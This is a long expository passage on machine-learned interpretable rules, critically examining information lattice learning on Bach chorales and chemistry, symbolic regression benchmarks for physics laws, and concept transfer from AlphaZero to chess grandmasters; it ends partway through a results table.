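minimise Δ(↑R, ξ),

subject to two requirements:

- R is minimal, which means that removing any rule would change ↑R.
- H(r) ≤ ε for every rule r in R.

Here Δ measures the difference between two distributions, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is the highest entropy a rule may have.

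The die shows what the entropy limit does:

| Groups | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0.88 |
| {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} | 0.97 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 1.57 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6} | 1.85 |
| Every face separately | 2.45 |

A limit of 1 bit allows the first two rules but excludes the others as too complex. With a limit of 2.5 bits, the system could use the whole die as a single rule. That would recover the die perfectly, but the reader would get the original data back instead of a summary.

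Searching every partition is impractical for anything much larger than a die. Six faces have 203 possible partitions, and ten outcomes have 115,975. The system therefore starts by building a limited collection of partitions from arithmetic and from symmetries such as moving every note by the same amount. Each partition has a label that describes how it groups the outcomes, so a person can tell what a rule is about.

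The search then adds one rule at a time, as the teacher does. Suppose it can choose from the first three partitions of the die and has an entropy limit of 1 bit. It starts with a probability of 1/6 for each face. The gap is 0.029 bits for odd and even faces but 0.004 for faces 1 to 4, so it adds the odd-and-even rule first. Lifting now gives each odd face 0.2 and each even face 0.133. Faces 1 to 4 add up to 0.667 instead of 0.7, so the search adds that rule too. It can't add the rule for the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, which have a gap of 0.014, because their entropy is over the limit.

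When the search runs out of rules below one limit, it can raise the limit and continue. For Bach's soprano and bass parts, Yu and colleagues started at 0.2 bits and raised the limit in steps of 3. The search first found that the soprano is above the bass. It then found the usual range of each voice, and that both mostly use the C major scale and form consonant intervals. These are most of the basic rules for individual chords in two-part writing.

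The range rule's labels are easy to calculate but don't correspond to anything singers use. The rule assigns each pitch to a numbered zone by dividing it by 8 and dropping the remainder, and its most common value is "soprano in zone 9, bass in zone 6". To explain the rule to singers, someone has to translate the zones back into notes.

This experiment also gives better evidence than the earlier one that the system can discover musical concepts. In 2016, the designers supplied division by 12, the size of an octave. In 2023, the system could divide by any number from 2 to 19, and the search selected 12 for the rules about scales and intervals. The designers still helped by moving all the chorales to C. Without that step, the scales of different keys would have mixed, and the histogram of notes would have been much flatter.

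### Closeness to Bach and ease of memorising

In the 2016 version, a setting called α controls how the teacher balances the gap against entropy. Raising α shifts the choice from rules with low entropy towards rules that quickly bring the student closer to Bach. Yu and colleagues compared three values of α, each with a sequence of 20 rules. They counted how many rules the student needed before the divergence between its distribution of complete chords and Bach's fell below 0.005. They also averaged the entropy of the rules up to that point, as a measure of how hard the rules are to memorise.

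| α | What the first six rules describe | Rules needed | Average entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Which of two voices is higher | ∞ (not reached in 20 rules) | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | Mostly which voice is higher, then the exact pitches of three voices | 12 | 4.97 |
| 1.0 | Mostly the exact pitches of three voices | 6 | 8.63 |

The trade-off between expressiveness and legibility is large. A student could learn all of the simplest rules, such as "the soprano is higher than the tenor", and still sound nothing like Bach. At the other extreme, a few rules bring the student very close to Bach, but an average of 8.63 bits corresponds to a histogram with about 400 equally common values. That is too many to state in one sentence, and learning such a histogram is close to memorising Bach's chords.

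The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise when judged by average bits per rule, but the total may matter more because a reader has to learn all the rules. The total is about 60 bits at the middle setting (12 × 4.97) and 52 at the highest (6 × 8.63), so the middle setting has both more rules and more bits to learn. The 20 rules at the lowest setting total 44 bits but don't reach the target.

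The total isn't a good measure of memorability either. A single rule that lists every chord with its frequency has a total of only 10.09 bits and closes the gap completely, yet it is the hardest of all to memorise. These figures therefore show how quickly the student approaches Bach at each setting, but they are a much weaker guide to how hard people would find the rules.

### What entropy misses

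Yu bases the use of entropy on research into how people learn concepts. This makes some sense, because a rule that almost always holds, such as "the soprano is above the bass", is easy to state and remember. However, Yu assumes in the thesis that the rules are interpretable instead of testing this on people, and entropy does not account for several things that affect memory.

One is the effort of learning the histogram itself. Entropy measures how uncertain the next outcome is for someone who already knows the probabilities. By this measure, the biased die, with an entropy of 2.45 bits, is easier to remember than a fair die, with 2.58. But "all faces are equally likely" fully describes the fair die, while describing the biased one takes several numbers.

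Entropy also doesn't measure how hard the groups are to describe. On the biased die, the group {2, 3, 6} has probability 0.6 and {1, 4, 5} has 0.4. This rule has the same entropy as the odd/even rule, but readers have to memorise its groups because no familiar word describes them. Restricting the search to partitions with labels removes most such groups, but a label can be obscure too.

Yu produced two courses on the chorales with MUS-ROVER II. In the slower one, the second to seventh rules came from combinations of operations. One such combination takes the notes of the top three voices, ignoring octaves, subtracts each from the next, and compares the two differences. The rules passed the entropy limit, but most of the rules that the faster course skipped had no direct counterpart in music theory, and Yu considered them unimportant. The soprano's scale was the eighth rule in the slower course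 and the second in the faster one.

How easy a rule is to understand also depends on what the reader already knows. The rule about the soprano's notes has an entropy of 2.93 bits, higher than the average for the easiest setting. But because the chorales are all in C, a pianist can remember it as "mostly white keys". Someone who has never seen a piano would have to learn seven of the 12 notes. A designer can use entropy to discard rules that are almost random, but should choose among the rest by how people describe and use them.

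### Rules as parts of a graphical model

*Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning* (Yu and Varshney, June 2026) connected the method with probabilistic graphical models, an older branch of statistics. These models represent a complicated distribution by showing how its variables depend on one another. In this reading, a partition defines a new variable determined by the outcome, such as whether a die shows an odd number. A rule is the distribution of that variable, and a set of rules is a list of constraints on the full distribution.

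The connection is closest if lifting maximises Shannon entropy, the measure defined earlier, instead of minimising the sum of squares. The result is then usually a product with one factor for each rule. For the die, the factors can be:

- 0.6 for an odd face and 0.4 for an even one;
- 0.35 for faces 1 to 4 and 0.3 for faces 5 and 6.

Face 1 has probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and face 6 has 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The full list is 0.21, 0.14, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12, which differs from the sum-of-squares answer by less than 0.004 for every face.

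A reader with these factors can work out the probability of any face with one multiplication, which isn't possible from the two rules alone. The die is an unusually easy case because each size group has equally many odd and even faces. For overlapping musical rules, such as the soprano's notes and its interval from the bass, the factors generally differ from the probabilities in the histograms, and a computer has to find them. The sum-of-squares version is easier to compute but doesn't generally give a product.

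Lifting multiplies the two probabilities as if being odd and being small were independent, so it gives the small odd faces a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That is close to the actual 0.4, but the same two rules also fit a die that never lands on 5. For example, faces 1 and 3 could have a probability of 0.6 together, faces 2 and 4 could have 0.1 together, and face 6 could have 0.3. Lifting would still give face 5 a probability of 0.18. Yu and Varshney point out that when two properties interact strongly, the system needs another rule that captures the interaction.

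They also warn against confusing the lattice with a Bayesian network, a graphical model whose arrows show how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. An arrow in the lattice only connects a finer partition with a coarser one, so it doesn't mean that one feature of a chord causes another.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't report new rules or tests on readers. Its most useful suggestion for a designer is to choose the rule set with the lowest value of

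D + a × (number of rules) + b × (total entropy) + c × (complexity of the descriptions),

where D is the divergence between the original distribution and the lifted one, and a, b and c are weights that the designer sets. The last term could penalise the group {2, 3, 6} more than "even faces", which an entropy limit cannot do. Yu and Varshney don't give a formula for it, so a designer would have to decide how to measure it, preferably by testing which descriptions readers can remember and apply.

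## Checking the learned music rules against textbooks and readers

A designer can check learned music rules against theory textbooks as well as against the music itself. The bank can check its loan rules only against what borrowers later did, because nobody has a list of the correct ones. If a system recovers the textbook rules from the chorales, its other rules deserve more attention. If it misses some, the designer can look for what the rule language lacks. Music suits this test because some of its rules are known and others may still be undiscovered.

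However, the designers also know the textbooks and may build that knowledge into the features, as they did with division by 12 in the 2016 version of MUS-ROVER.

### Seventy-five topics from a syllabus

Yu and colleagues compared the learned rules with 75 topics from a University of Illinois course that reviews the whole of undergraduate music theory:

| Outcome | Topics | Share of all 75 | Share of the 68 within reach of the input |
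|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 45 | 60% | 66% |
| Missed: information not in the input | 7 | 9% | – |
| Missed: longer-range structure | 18 | 24% | 26% |
| Missed: special encoding needed | 5 | 7% | 7% |

They report 66%, leaving out seven topics because the system receives only pitches and durations. Some of these topics concern accents, and others depend on how a composer spells a note. In C major, the German sixth chord consists of A flat, C, E flat and F sharp. If the composer writes G flat instead of F sharp, the piano keys are the same, but the chord is a dominant seventh that normally leads to a different chord. No method could tell the two spellings apart from pitch numbers alone, so 66% is the fairer measure of the learning method, while 60% is the better measure of how much of the course the system covers.

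Yu and colleagues estimate that handling longer-range structure could raise coverage to at most 84% of all 75 topics, which should be compared with 60%, not 66%. The estimate is too generous because one of the 18 topics is sonata form, and chorales are short hymns that don't contain it.

Most of the 18 topics show a limit of the rule language. One is the dominant function, the role of chords that create tension and lead back to the home chord. In C major, both G–B–D and B–D–F can play this role. The system groups chords by their notes and then learns what tends to follow each group. To discover the dominant function, it would have to group chords by what follows them. Yu and colleagues think the current rules capture some of this indirectly, but a reader would have to work it out by comparing many histograms.

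According to the paper, all 30 missed topics were ones the system had no way to state, so the comparison tests expressiveness better than it tests learning. For each recovered topic, the paper lists the relevant features and the number of successive chords, but not the learned probabilities. "Pitch" counts as recovered because the system has a feature for the pitch of each voice, which is simply the input. A stricter comparison would count a topic as recovered only if the most likely values in the learned histogram agreed with the textbook, and would have someone outside the project judge.

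The system did much better on the early part of the course, recovering 34 of the 43 topics in the first nine lectures but only 11 of the 32 after that. The early lectures deal mostly with notes, intervals and single chords, and the later ones more with function and form. The percentages also depend on how the syllabus divides the subject. For example, three lectures on applied chords count as three successes, and three on the period, a type of two-part phrase, as three failures.

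A second comparison used five operations that the theorist Dmitri Tymoczko considers basic to harmony. The system can express four of them: moving a note by an octave, exchanging voices, moving all the notes by the same amount, and turning a chord upside down. It can't express the fifth operation, adding a voice that doubles an existing note, because the system's operations never change the number of voices.

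### A ban and a low probability

Textbooks forbid parallel fifths, while the learned rule gives them a small probability. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (2018) words this rule as "parallel perfect octaves/fifths are rare". The two are compatible because the ban is meant for students' exercises and the probability describes Bach's music, which contains some consecutive fifths and octaves.

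To turn the probability into a ban, someone has to choose a threshold below which an event counts as forbidden. The reader then no longer knows how rare the event was. The ban may also cover too much, since an unusual chord that textbooks allow can be just as rare as one they forbid. A low probability doesn't show whether Bach avoided something or just seldom needed it.

Translation in the other direction, from a textbook ban to a probability, works less well. A literal ban means a probability of zero, and a single pair of parallel fifths in the chorales proves that wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Bach and the ban would then be infinite. Any other probability would have to come from the music, because the textbook doesn't contain one. Yu and colleagues add that hard-coded rules may produce "mechanical" music, and give the example of the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that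 a computer generated in the 1950s.

The learned rule may not describe the same event as the textbook ban. The features that Yu and colleagues match with parallel fifths and octaves give only the interval between two voices, ignoring octaves. They therefore show a fifth following a fifth both when the voices move from C and G to D and A, which textbooks forbid, and when the voices repeat C and G, which textbooks allow. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 fifths lead to another fifth, and that 20 of those 30 are repeated notes. The histogram would show 3%, although only 1% are parallel fifths. A feature for whether both voices moved would separate the two cases.

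*Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) describes the learned laws as having "the same human-interpretable form as an undergraduate textbook". The 2023 paper is more accurate about this because it lists form as one of three known differences between the learned rules and textbook theory. The other two are that the input is limited and that the learned rules apply only to the music they come from.

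### How new are the new rules?

Yu and colleagues also describe rules that are not in the textbooks. One concerns the tritone, which usually resolves to a third or a sixth but in the chorales sometimes moves to another dissonance, such as a minor seventh. They compare this to an escape tone or changing tone, both decorative notes in a melody.

The pattern may have a more ordinary explanation. The dominant seventh chord in C major contains G, B, D and F. If the bass sings B and the soprano F, they form a tritone. If the bass then drops to G while the soprano holds F, they form a minor seventh, but the chord is the same and the tension is still unresolved. Textbooks allow this. A musicologist would want to know how many of the cases are of this kind before calling the pattern new.

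Another finding is "figured soprano". Baroque musicians often wrote a chord as a bass note with figures for the intervals above it, which is called figured bass. Figured soprano describes the chord downwards from the top note instead. These are the entropies for each voice:

| Voice from which the chord is described | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Bass | 4.34 |
| Soprano | 4.76 |
| Alto | 4.78 |
| Tenor | 4.80 |

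The figures confirm that the bass is the best starting point for Bach. Yu and colleagues call the soprano the next alternative, but its lead over the alto is only 0.02 bits, which is too small to mean much without an estimate of the uncertainty. They cite Casey Sokol, a music professor who wrote about figured soprano in 2016, as independent confirmation. Sokol's work suggests that the idea is useful to musicians, but it also shows that it wasn't new. Sokol wrote that the exercises were "not anything new in their ideation".

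The third finding is the "interval of intervals", the difference between the gaps separating neighboring notes in a chord. The notes C, E and G are 4 and 3 half steps apart, so the difference is 1. With E flat instead of E, the gaps are 3 and 4 and the difference is −1. The system often selected such features, and Yu and colleagues suggest that they might reveal an unknown structure in chords. In Yu's thesis, however, the faster of the two courses skipped a rule of this kind, and Yu considered most of the skipped rules unimportant.

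The paper included these findings because they interested colleagues at the university's music school. Their interest is a sensible reason to investigate a rule, but weak evidence that the rule is new. A better test would mix the candidate rules with little-known textbook rules and rules learned from scrambled music. Musicologists who didn't know where each rule came from could then judge whether it was true, whether it was already known, and whether it was worth knowing.

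### Students reading histograms

To find out whether people could interpret the rules, Yu and colleagues gave 25 histograms to 23 students on a degree course in computer science and music. The students had basic training in both subjects but had never seen the system's rules. They first spent about an hour reading instructions that explained eight terms, then had two weeks to describe each histogram's meaning in musical language. Repeating the numbers didn't count, so a chord with the remainders 0, 0, 4 and 7 had to become something like "a C major triad".

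Eleven of the rules were about single chords, and 14 were about what follows a given chord. Each was worth two points. Yu and colleagues published the scores in 2020:

| Score out of 50 | Students |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3 |
| 40 to 49 | 7 |
| 30 to 39 | 2 |
| 20 to 29 | 4 |
| 10 to 19 | 1 |
| Below 10 | 1 |
| Did not do the work | 5 |

Of the 18 students who did the work, 12 scored at least 30. The average for the 18 must lie between about 32 and 40 points, or 64% to 80%. A university news article by O'Boyle (2023), *(Re)discovering music theory*, says the students were right in a "vast majority" of cases, which is generous for an average in that range. Leaving out the other five students is reasonable if they were busy, but some may have given up because the histograms were too hard.

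Students lost many points by reversing the condition, which turned a rule about what follows a chord into one about what comes before it. Since 14 of the 25 rules had such a condition, a student who always made this mistake could lose up to 28 points. The researchers blamed the students' lack of experience with such models. A designer could make the mistake less likely by putting the previous chord on the left and the next chord on the right, with an arrow between them.

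The marking probably raised the scores. After the students had handed in their work, the researchers announced the keywords they would look for and discussed them with the class for 80 minutes. Students could object to a keyword or propose others, and the researchers told them to argue for their own keywords if they wanted high marks. This keeps valid but unexpected answers from losing points, but it also lets students negotiate what counts as correct after submitting their work. The researchers graded the work themselves, and the papers report no second marker. Two outside musicians could have agreed on the keywords in advance and graded the answers independently. Students could still have added keywords during the discussion if the researchers had reported the scores both before and after the additions.

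A more basic problem is that students could earn points from what they already knew. The instructions asked whether each histogram agreed with a known rule, and every histogram contained at least one familiar concept. A student who saw that a rule was about the interval between soprano and bass could write "mostly consonant" without looking at the bars. Giving another group the same labels with the bars in a random order would show how often this happens.

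The study also didn't compare histograms with other ways of presenting the same rules, such as sentences or short tables of the most likely values. The scores therefore show that many students with this training can make sense of the histograms, but not whether histograms are a good way to present the rules. No one had to apply a rule to a new chord, as a forward-simulation test of legibility would require.

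### Where the score of 0.82 comes from

Yu and colleagues also report a "causability" score of 0.82. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced this scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* as a quick questionnaire for users. A user rates ten statements, such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so the lowest possible score is 0.2 and a user who is neutral on everything gives 0.6.

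The researchers, not the students, filled in this questionnaire, basing the ten ratings partly on the students' marks. They converted marks of 40 or more to a 5, marks in the 30s to a 4 and so on, averaged the results for the 18 students and rounded to 4. They used this 4 as the rating for four of the ten statements. If the five students who did no work had each counted as a 1, the average would have rounded to 3 and the final score would have been 0.74.

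Some of the other ratings are hard to defend. The researchers gave "I did not need support" a 5 because the students worked independently, but the assignment didn't allow them to get help. They also gave "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations" a 5 because the students reported none, yet Yu's thesis contains a case in which 16 learned rules for the next chord could not all be true at once. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor's ratings of a tool for predicting heart disease, which came to 0.86. Comparing that with 0.82 would be meaningless, because 0.86 is based on a user's opinion and 0.82 on the researchers' estimate of what users might think.

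### If-then rules for playing Mozart

Musical rules don't have to be histograms. Widmer (2002), in *Machine Discoveries*, learned if-then rules about how a pianist departs from the written score, using performances of 13 Mozart sonatas. The learning method, which Widmer described in more detail in 2003, divides the data into parts and learns rules from each. It then groups similar rules, replaces each group with a more general rule and keeps the best. The result was 17 simple rules. One of them says:

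- If two notes of equal length come before a longer note, and the second of the two falls on a weak beat, lengthen that second note.

This rule applied to 2,482 notes, and the pianist had lengthened 1,894 of them, or 76%. The published percentages imply that the pianist lengthened about 40% of all the notes in the data, so the rule is much better than chance, but it covers only 14% of the lengthened notes.

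A pianist can apply this if-then rule to a new piece more easily than a histogram. Because the condition comes first, the pianist is also less likely to read the rule backwards. The sentence alone makes the rule sound certain, but adding "about three times in four" fixes that. A histogram gives a probability for every possible value, whereas an if-then rule doesn't cover cases outside its condition. The if-then form is probably better for a student who wants to know what to do, and the histogram for a musicologist studying how often Bach broke a rule.

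MUS-ROVER could not express the condition about weak beats because its input has no metre. Widmer's rules make definite predictions, so they were also easy to test on other recordings, and they held up well for other performers and styles. But note-by-note rules have limits, and both projects had a gap in long-range structure. Widmer and Goebl (2004) describe a later model that combines note-by-note rules with patterns for larger musical units.

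### Musical concepts inside newer models

Recent neural networks capture some of the structure that the histograms missed. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham studied Aria, a music model similar in design to a language model, in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026). They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a known label from a network's internal activity. On Bach's chorales, the probes identified the key correctly up to 65.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 keys, and distinguished major from minor with up to 82.1% accuracy. Always guessing "major" may be right well over 50% of the time, since about two thirds of the cadences (phrase endings) in a related experiment came from chorales in major keys.

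Many of the probes' errors in identifying keys made musical sense, since they often confused keys that share the same notes, such as C major and A minor. Silberschein and colleagues also showed that harmony affects what the model writes. Lowering one note of the second-to-last chord by a half step reduced the share of major-key passages that ended on the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

None of this gives a reader a rule, because a probe can show that information about the key is present but not how the model works the key out, and someone has to supply the concept of key first. Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, looked for the mechanism in two other models. They traced which connections between parts of the input led each model to predict a return to the home chord. Removing fewer than 6% of these connections destroyed most of the models' ability to make the prediction, while removing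 the same number at random had almost no effect. But the important connections differed from one passage to the next, so they did not find one fixed mechanism to write down as a rule.

Other researchers took their concepts from the model itself. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of the audio generator MusicGen into features, of which 4,697 remained after filtering. Some matched familiar categories, such as Japanese taiko drums and baroque harpsichord. Others, such as a single sustained note on any instrument, had no standard name. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) linked similar features to pitch, loudness and timbre.

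Someone could build rules from these concepts, but they aren't rules themselves, and their names need testing. Singh and colleagues used software to propose labels, then asked 80 people to listen to three examples of each feature and choose the best label. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for labels from audio classifiers and 3.19 for labels from a general AI model. People can be confident that a label is the best of those offered even if it is too broad, and the study didn't ask them to use the label to sort new clips. As with Bach's chorales, the lack of a standard name is weak evidence that a pattern is new to musicians.

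*Discovering "Words" in Music* (2025) also learns patterns directly from written music, looking for recurring ones that allow a short description of it. Its patterns had an overlap of 0.61 with those that experts marked, where overlap is the amount of material marked by both the method and the experts, divided by the amount marked by either. If each marked 100 notes, they would have about 76 in common. Whether this is a good result depends on how closely two experts would agree with each other.

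*Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (Ren, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a readable set of rules. Its system starts with known relations between chords, such as one chord leading to another whose root is a fifth lower, then looks for combinations worth defining as reusable patterns. Explaining the chords of three jazz tunes took 87 units with the basic relations alone and 58 with patterns shared across the tunes, of which 27 were for the tunes and 31 for the definitions. When the system learned patterns separately for each tune, the total was 75.

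One of the shared patterns is the ii–V–I progression, a sequence of chords on the second, fifth and first notes of the scale that every jazz student learns. The system found it four times without having its name or definition. In the tune "Sunny", its analysis also matched expert analyses of a passage that looks like a chain of falling fifths but isn't one.

In "Red Clay", the experts treat the opening chord as the home chord on which the whole passage rests. The system instead analyses it as a step towards the fifth chord, because that lets it use one pattern in two places. This makes the explanation shorter, but a musician would probably find it odd. Ren and colleagues suggest that a larger collection of tunes would favour more general patterns and might correct such readings, but their program is still too slow to try this.

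## Rules learned in chemistry and physics, and ideas learned in chess

Chemistry and physics also have textbooks, so a designer can compare learned rules with known laws. No textbook covers what the strongest chess programs know, but people who have learned something from such a program should find better moves.

### Elements treated like notes

Yu and colleagues applied information lattice learning, the method that recovered rules from Bach's chorales, to chemical compounds without changing its settings. An atomic number, which is an element's position in the periodic table, took the place of a pitch. The data covered the first 20 elements, hydrogen to calcium. For each pair, in the order a formula gives them, the data recorded only whether a database of materials lists such a compound. The system learned four rules:

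| Feature | What the histogram shows |
|---|---|
| Second element, divided by 18 without the remainder | It is never argon, potassium or calcium |
| Second element, remainder after dividing by 8 | It is mostly hydrogen or from the groups of fluorine, oxygen, nitrogen and carbon |
| First element, remainder after dividing by 8 | It is mostly from the groups of lithium, beryllium, carbon and boron |
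| Difference between the two, remainder after dividing by 8 | Differences of 2, 4 and 6 are common |

The search chose 8 as the divisor here and 12 for music. Chemical properties repeat every eight elements in this part of the table, so lithium (3), sodium (11) and potassium (19), all soft and reactive metals, leave the same remainder. The pattern breaks down after calcium because ten other metals come next. Bromine (35), for example, belongs with fluorine and chlorine but leaves a remainder of 3, like lithium. The choice of elements helped the system, much as moving every chorale to C did.

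The first rule reflects both how elements behave and how chemists write formulas. Argon is missing because it hardly ever forms compounds, while potassium and calcium are missing because chemists write the metal first, as in KCl. Yu and colleagues mention both reasons, but the histogram doesn't distinguish them. Their interpretation of the fourth rule covers only some of the compounds that fit it. They take differences of 2 and 6 to mean that lithium's group combines with fluorine's, as in sodium chloride (17 − 11 = 6), and a difference of 4 to mean that beryllium's group combines with oxygen's. But carbon dioxide also has a difference of 2, and aluminium chloride has a difference of 4.

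Yu and colleagues write that the rules "align well with known rules" of bonding and naming. They make this comparison only in words, without a list of topics like the music syllabus, so nobody can say what share of basic chemistry the system recovered. The system can't learn that water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, because the data don't include how many atoms of each element combine.

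### Searching for a formula

In physics, the usual learned rule is an equation. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, and it chooses the form of the formula as well as the numbers in it. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, describe the usual goal as finding the formula h with the lowest value of

average error of h on the data + λ × complexity of h,

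where λ sets the price of complexity, as it does for the leaves of a tree. The most common search method, genetic programming, evolves formulas by swapping parts between the best ones.

Suppose a ball rolls down a ramp and its true distance from a mark, in metres, is t² after t seconds. Someone measures 1.0, 3.9, 9.0 and 16.3 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The true law is wrong by 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so its average squared error is (0 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.09)/4 = 0.025. The longer formula t² + 0.1t − 0.2 is wrong by 0.1 each time, so its average squared error is only 0.010. If each number, variable and operation counts as one unit of complexity, the two formulas compare like this:

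| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score with λ = 0.001 | Score with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² | 3 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| t² + 0.1t − 0.2 | 9 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.100 |

The true law scores better only if λ is above 0.0025 (0.015/6). But the same penalty would also remove the extra terms if they were real, that is, if the ball had started 0.2 metres behind the mark, already moving at 0.1 metres per second. Four noisy measurements can't show whether the terms are real, but checking where the ball started could.

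### How often programs find the right equation

To test a method, researchers generate data from a known equation and check whether the method finds it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count an equation as recovered if the answer differs from it only by an added constant or a constant factor. A close fit is much easier to achieve. *SRCO* (2026) gives these results for 120 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, where a close fit explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the data:

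| Method | Close fit | Exact equation |
|---|---|---|
| Operon | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| PySR | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| SRCO, the paper's own method | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| E2E, a pre-trained neural network | 15.0% | 2.7% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered at least 96.5% of 40 equations from the same lectures, and that every kind of method does worse as equations get longer. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compared a new method with PySR on 12 short formulas. Both fitted the same share of the formulas almost perfectly, but the new method found the exact formula for 75.0% of the 12 and PySR for 8.3%, a difference that would not show in a comparison of errors alone.

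### Equations a model may already know

Recovering a famous equation is weak evidence of discovery if the equation was in the system's training data. A language model given columns named "mass 1", "mass 2", "distance" and "force" can write F = Gm₁m₂/r² without using the measurements. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such recall. When a small language model proposed formulas for 100 of Feynman's equations, its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually improve more gradually.

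A harder test has two parts. The first has 111 problems that rearrange known equations so that a former input becomes the output. For example, the law of gravity could be rearranged to predict distance from the force and the masses, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. An equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might include the usual −kA², where A is a concentration, and an invented kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

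The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the equations with invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. Formulas that predicted well again often had the wrong form. In materials science, one method's formulas stayed within 10% of the correct value at every test point in 88% of problems, but had the right form in only 20%. The language models in these tests are now old, but *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still reports single-digit percentages on the same benchmark. It used a newer model to judge whether formulas matched, which may account for part of the difference.

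Rearranging an equation disguises it only partly because, as *A-SR* (2026) points out, recognisable pieces survive and a model that remembers the original can do the algebra. Other benchmarks therefore change the law itself. NewtonBench, which *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses to test its method, has altered laws in 12 areas of physics, including one in which gravity weakens with r^1.5 instead of r². A model that recites Newton's law gets this wrong, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) treats such an answer as direct evidence of how the model reasons. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, where the model plans its own experiments and must submit both a program and an explanation in words.

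In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models' memory of published formulas by giving them only the names of the inputs and outputs for 118 problems from current research. All 14 reproduced the best published formula for the same 11 problems, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most, at 44.1%. The researchers then added new terms to published formulas and let the models query a simulator. GPT-6 had the highest average score for structure, 72 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 59. The published formula without any of the new terms earns 50, so these scores are not percentages of laws discovered.

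### Short formulas that nobody understands

Another candidate law for the ball is t^2.01. Its average squared error is 0.008, lower than either earlier formula's, and its complexity is 3, the same as for t². It therefore ranks first at any value of λ, although it is wrong. Counting digits toward complexity would help, since 2.01 has more of them than 2. But a physicist would reject t^2.01 because steady acceleration gives an exponent of exactly 2 and no known mechanism gives 2.01.

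Gambhir and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can follow its structure, and explainable if they can also connect that structure with what they know about the subject. In their view, a genuine discovery needs both. The formula t^2.01 is interpretable because anyone with a calculator can use it, but nobody can say why it should hold. The units connect t² + 0.1t − 0.2 with what people know, because they make 0.1 a speed and 0.2 a distance that someone can check.

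A formula that fits the data well still needs this check. On a nuclear physics problem, Huang and colleagues found that one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. They also scored formulas for validity against scientific requirements taken from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half, which is barely better than chance.

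Checking formulas against known science can also lead researchers to reject a true law because it is new. A physicist in a NewtonBench world would be wrong to reject r^1.5 because it looks odd. An unexplained formula should therefore lead to another experiment, preferably under conditions where it and the familiar law predict clearly different results. For the ball, t² and t^2.01 differ by only 0.2 metres after four seconds but by 2.3 metres after ten.

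### Teaching grandmasters by example

A learned idea may have no formula at all. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted ideas from it and taught them to four current or former world champions. They worked in four steps:

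1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in its network that separated them.
3. They used positions with the same pattern to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in them. They kept a pattern only if this helped on new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
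4. They removed another 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not express them better than human games did.

Each pattern is a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. If z⁺ is the layer's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a worse one, v must satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. The method favours lists with many zeros, but each list has 16,384 entries, so no player could read it as a rule.

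The grandmasters therefore saw only puzzles. They first solved four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new ones for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

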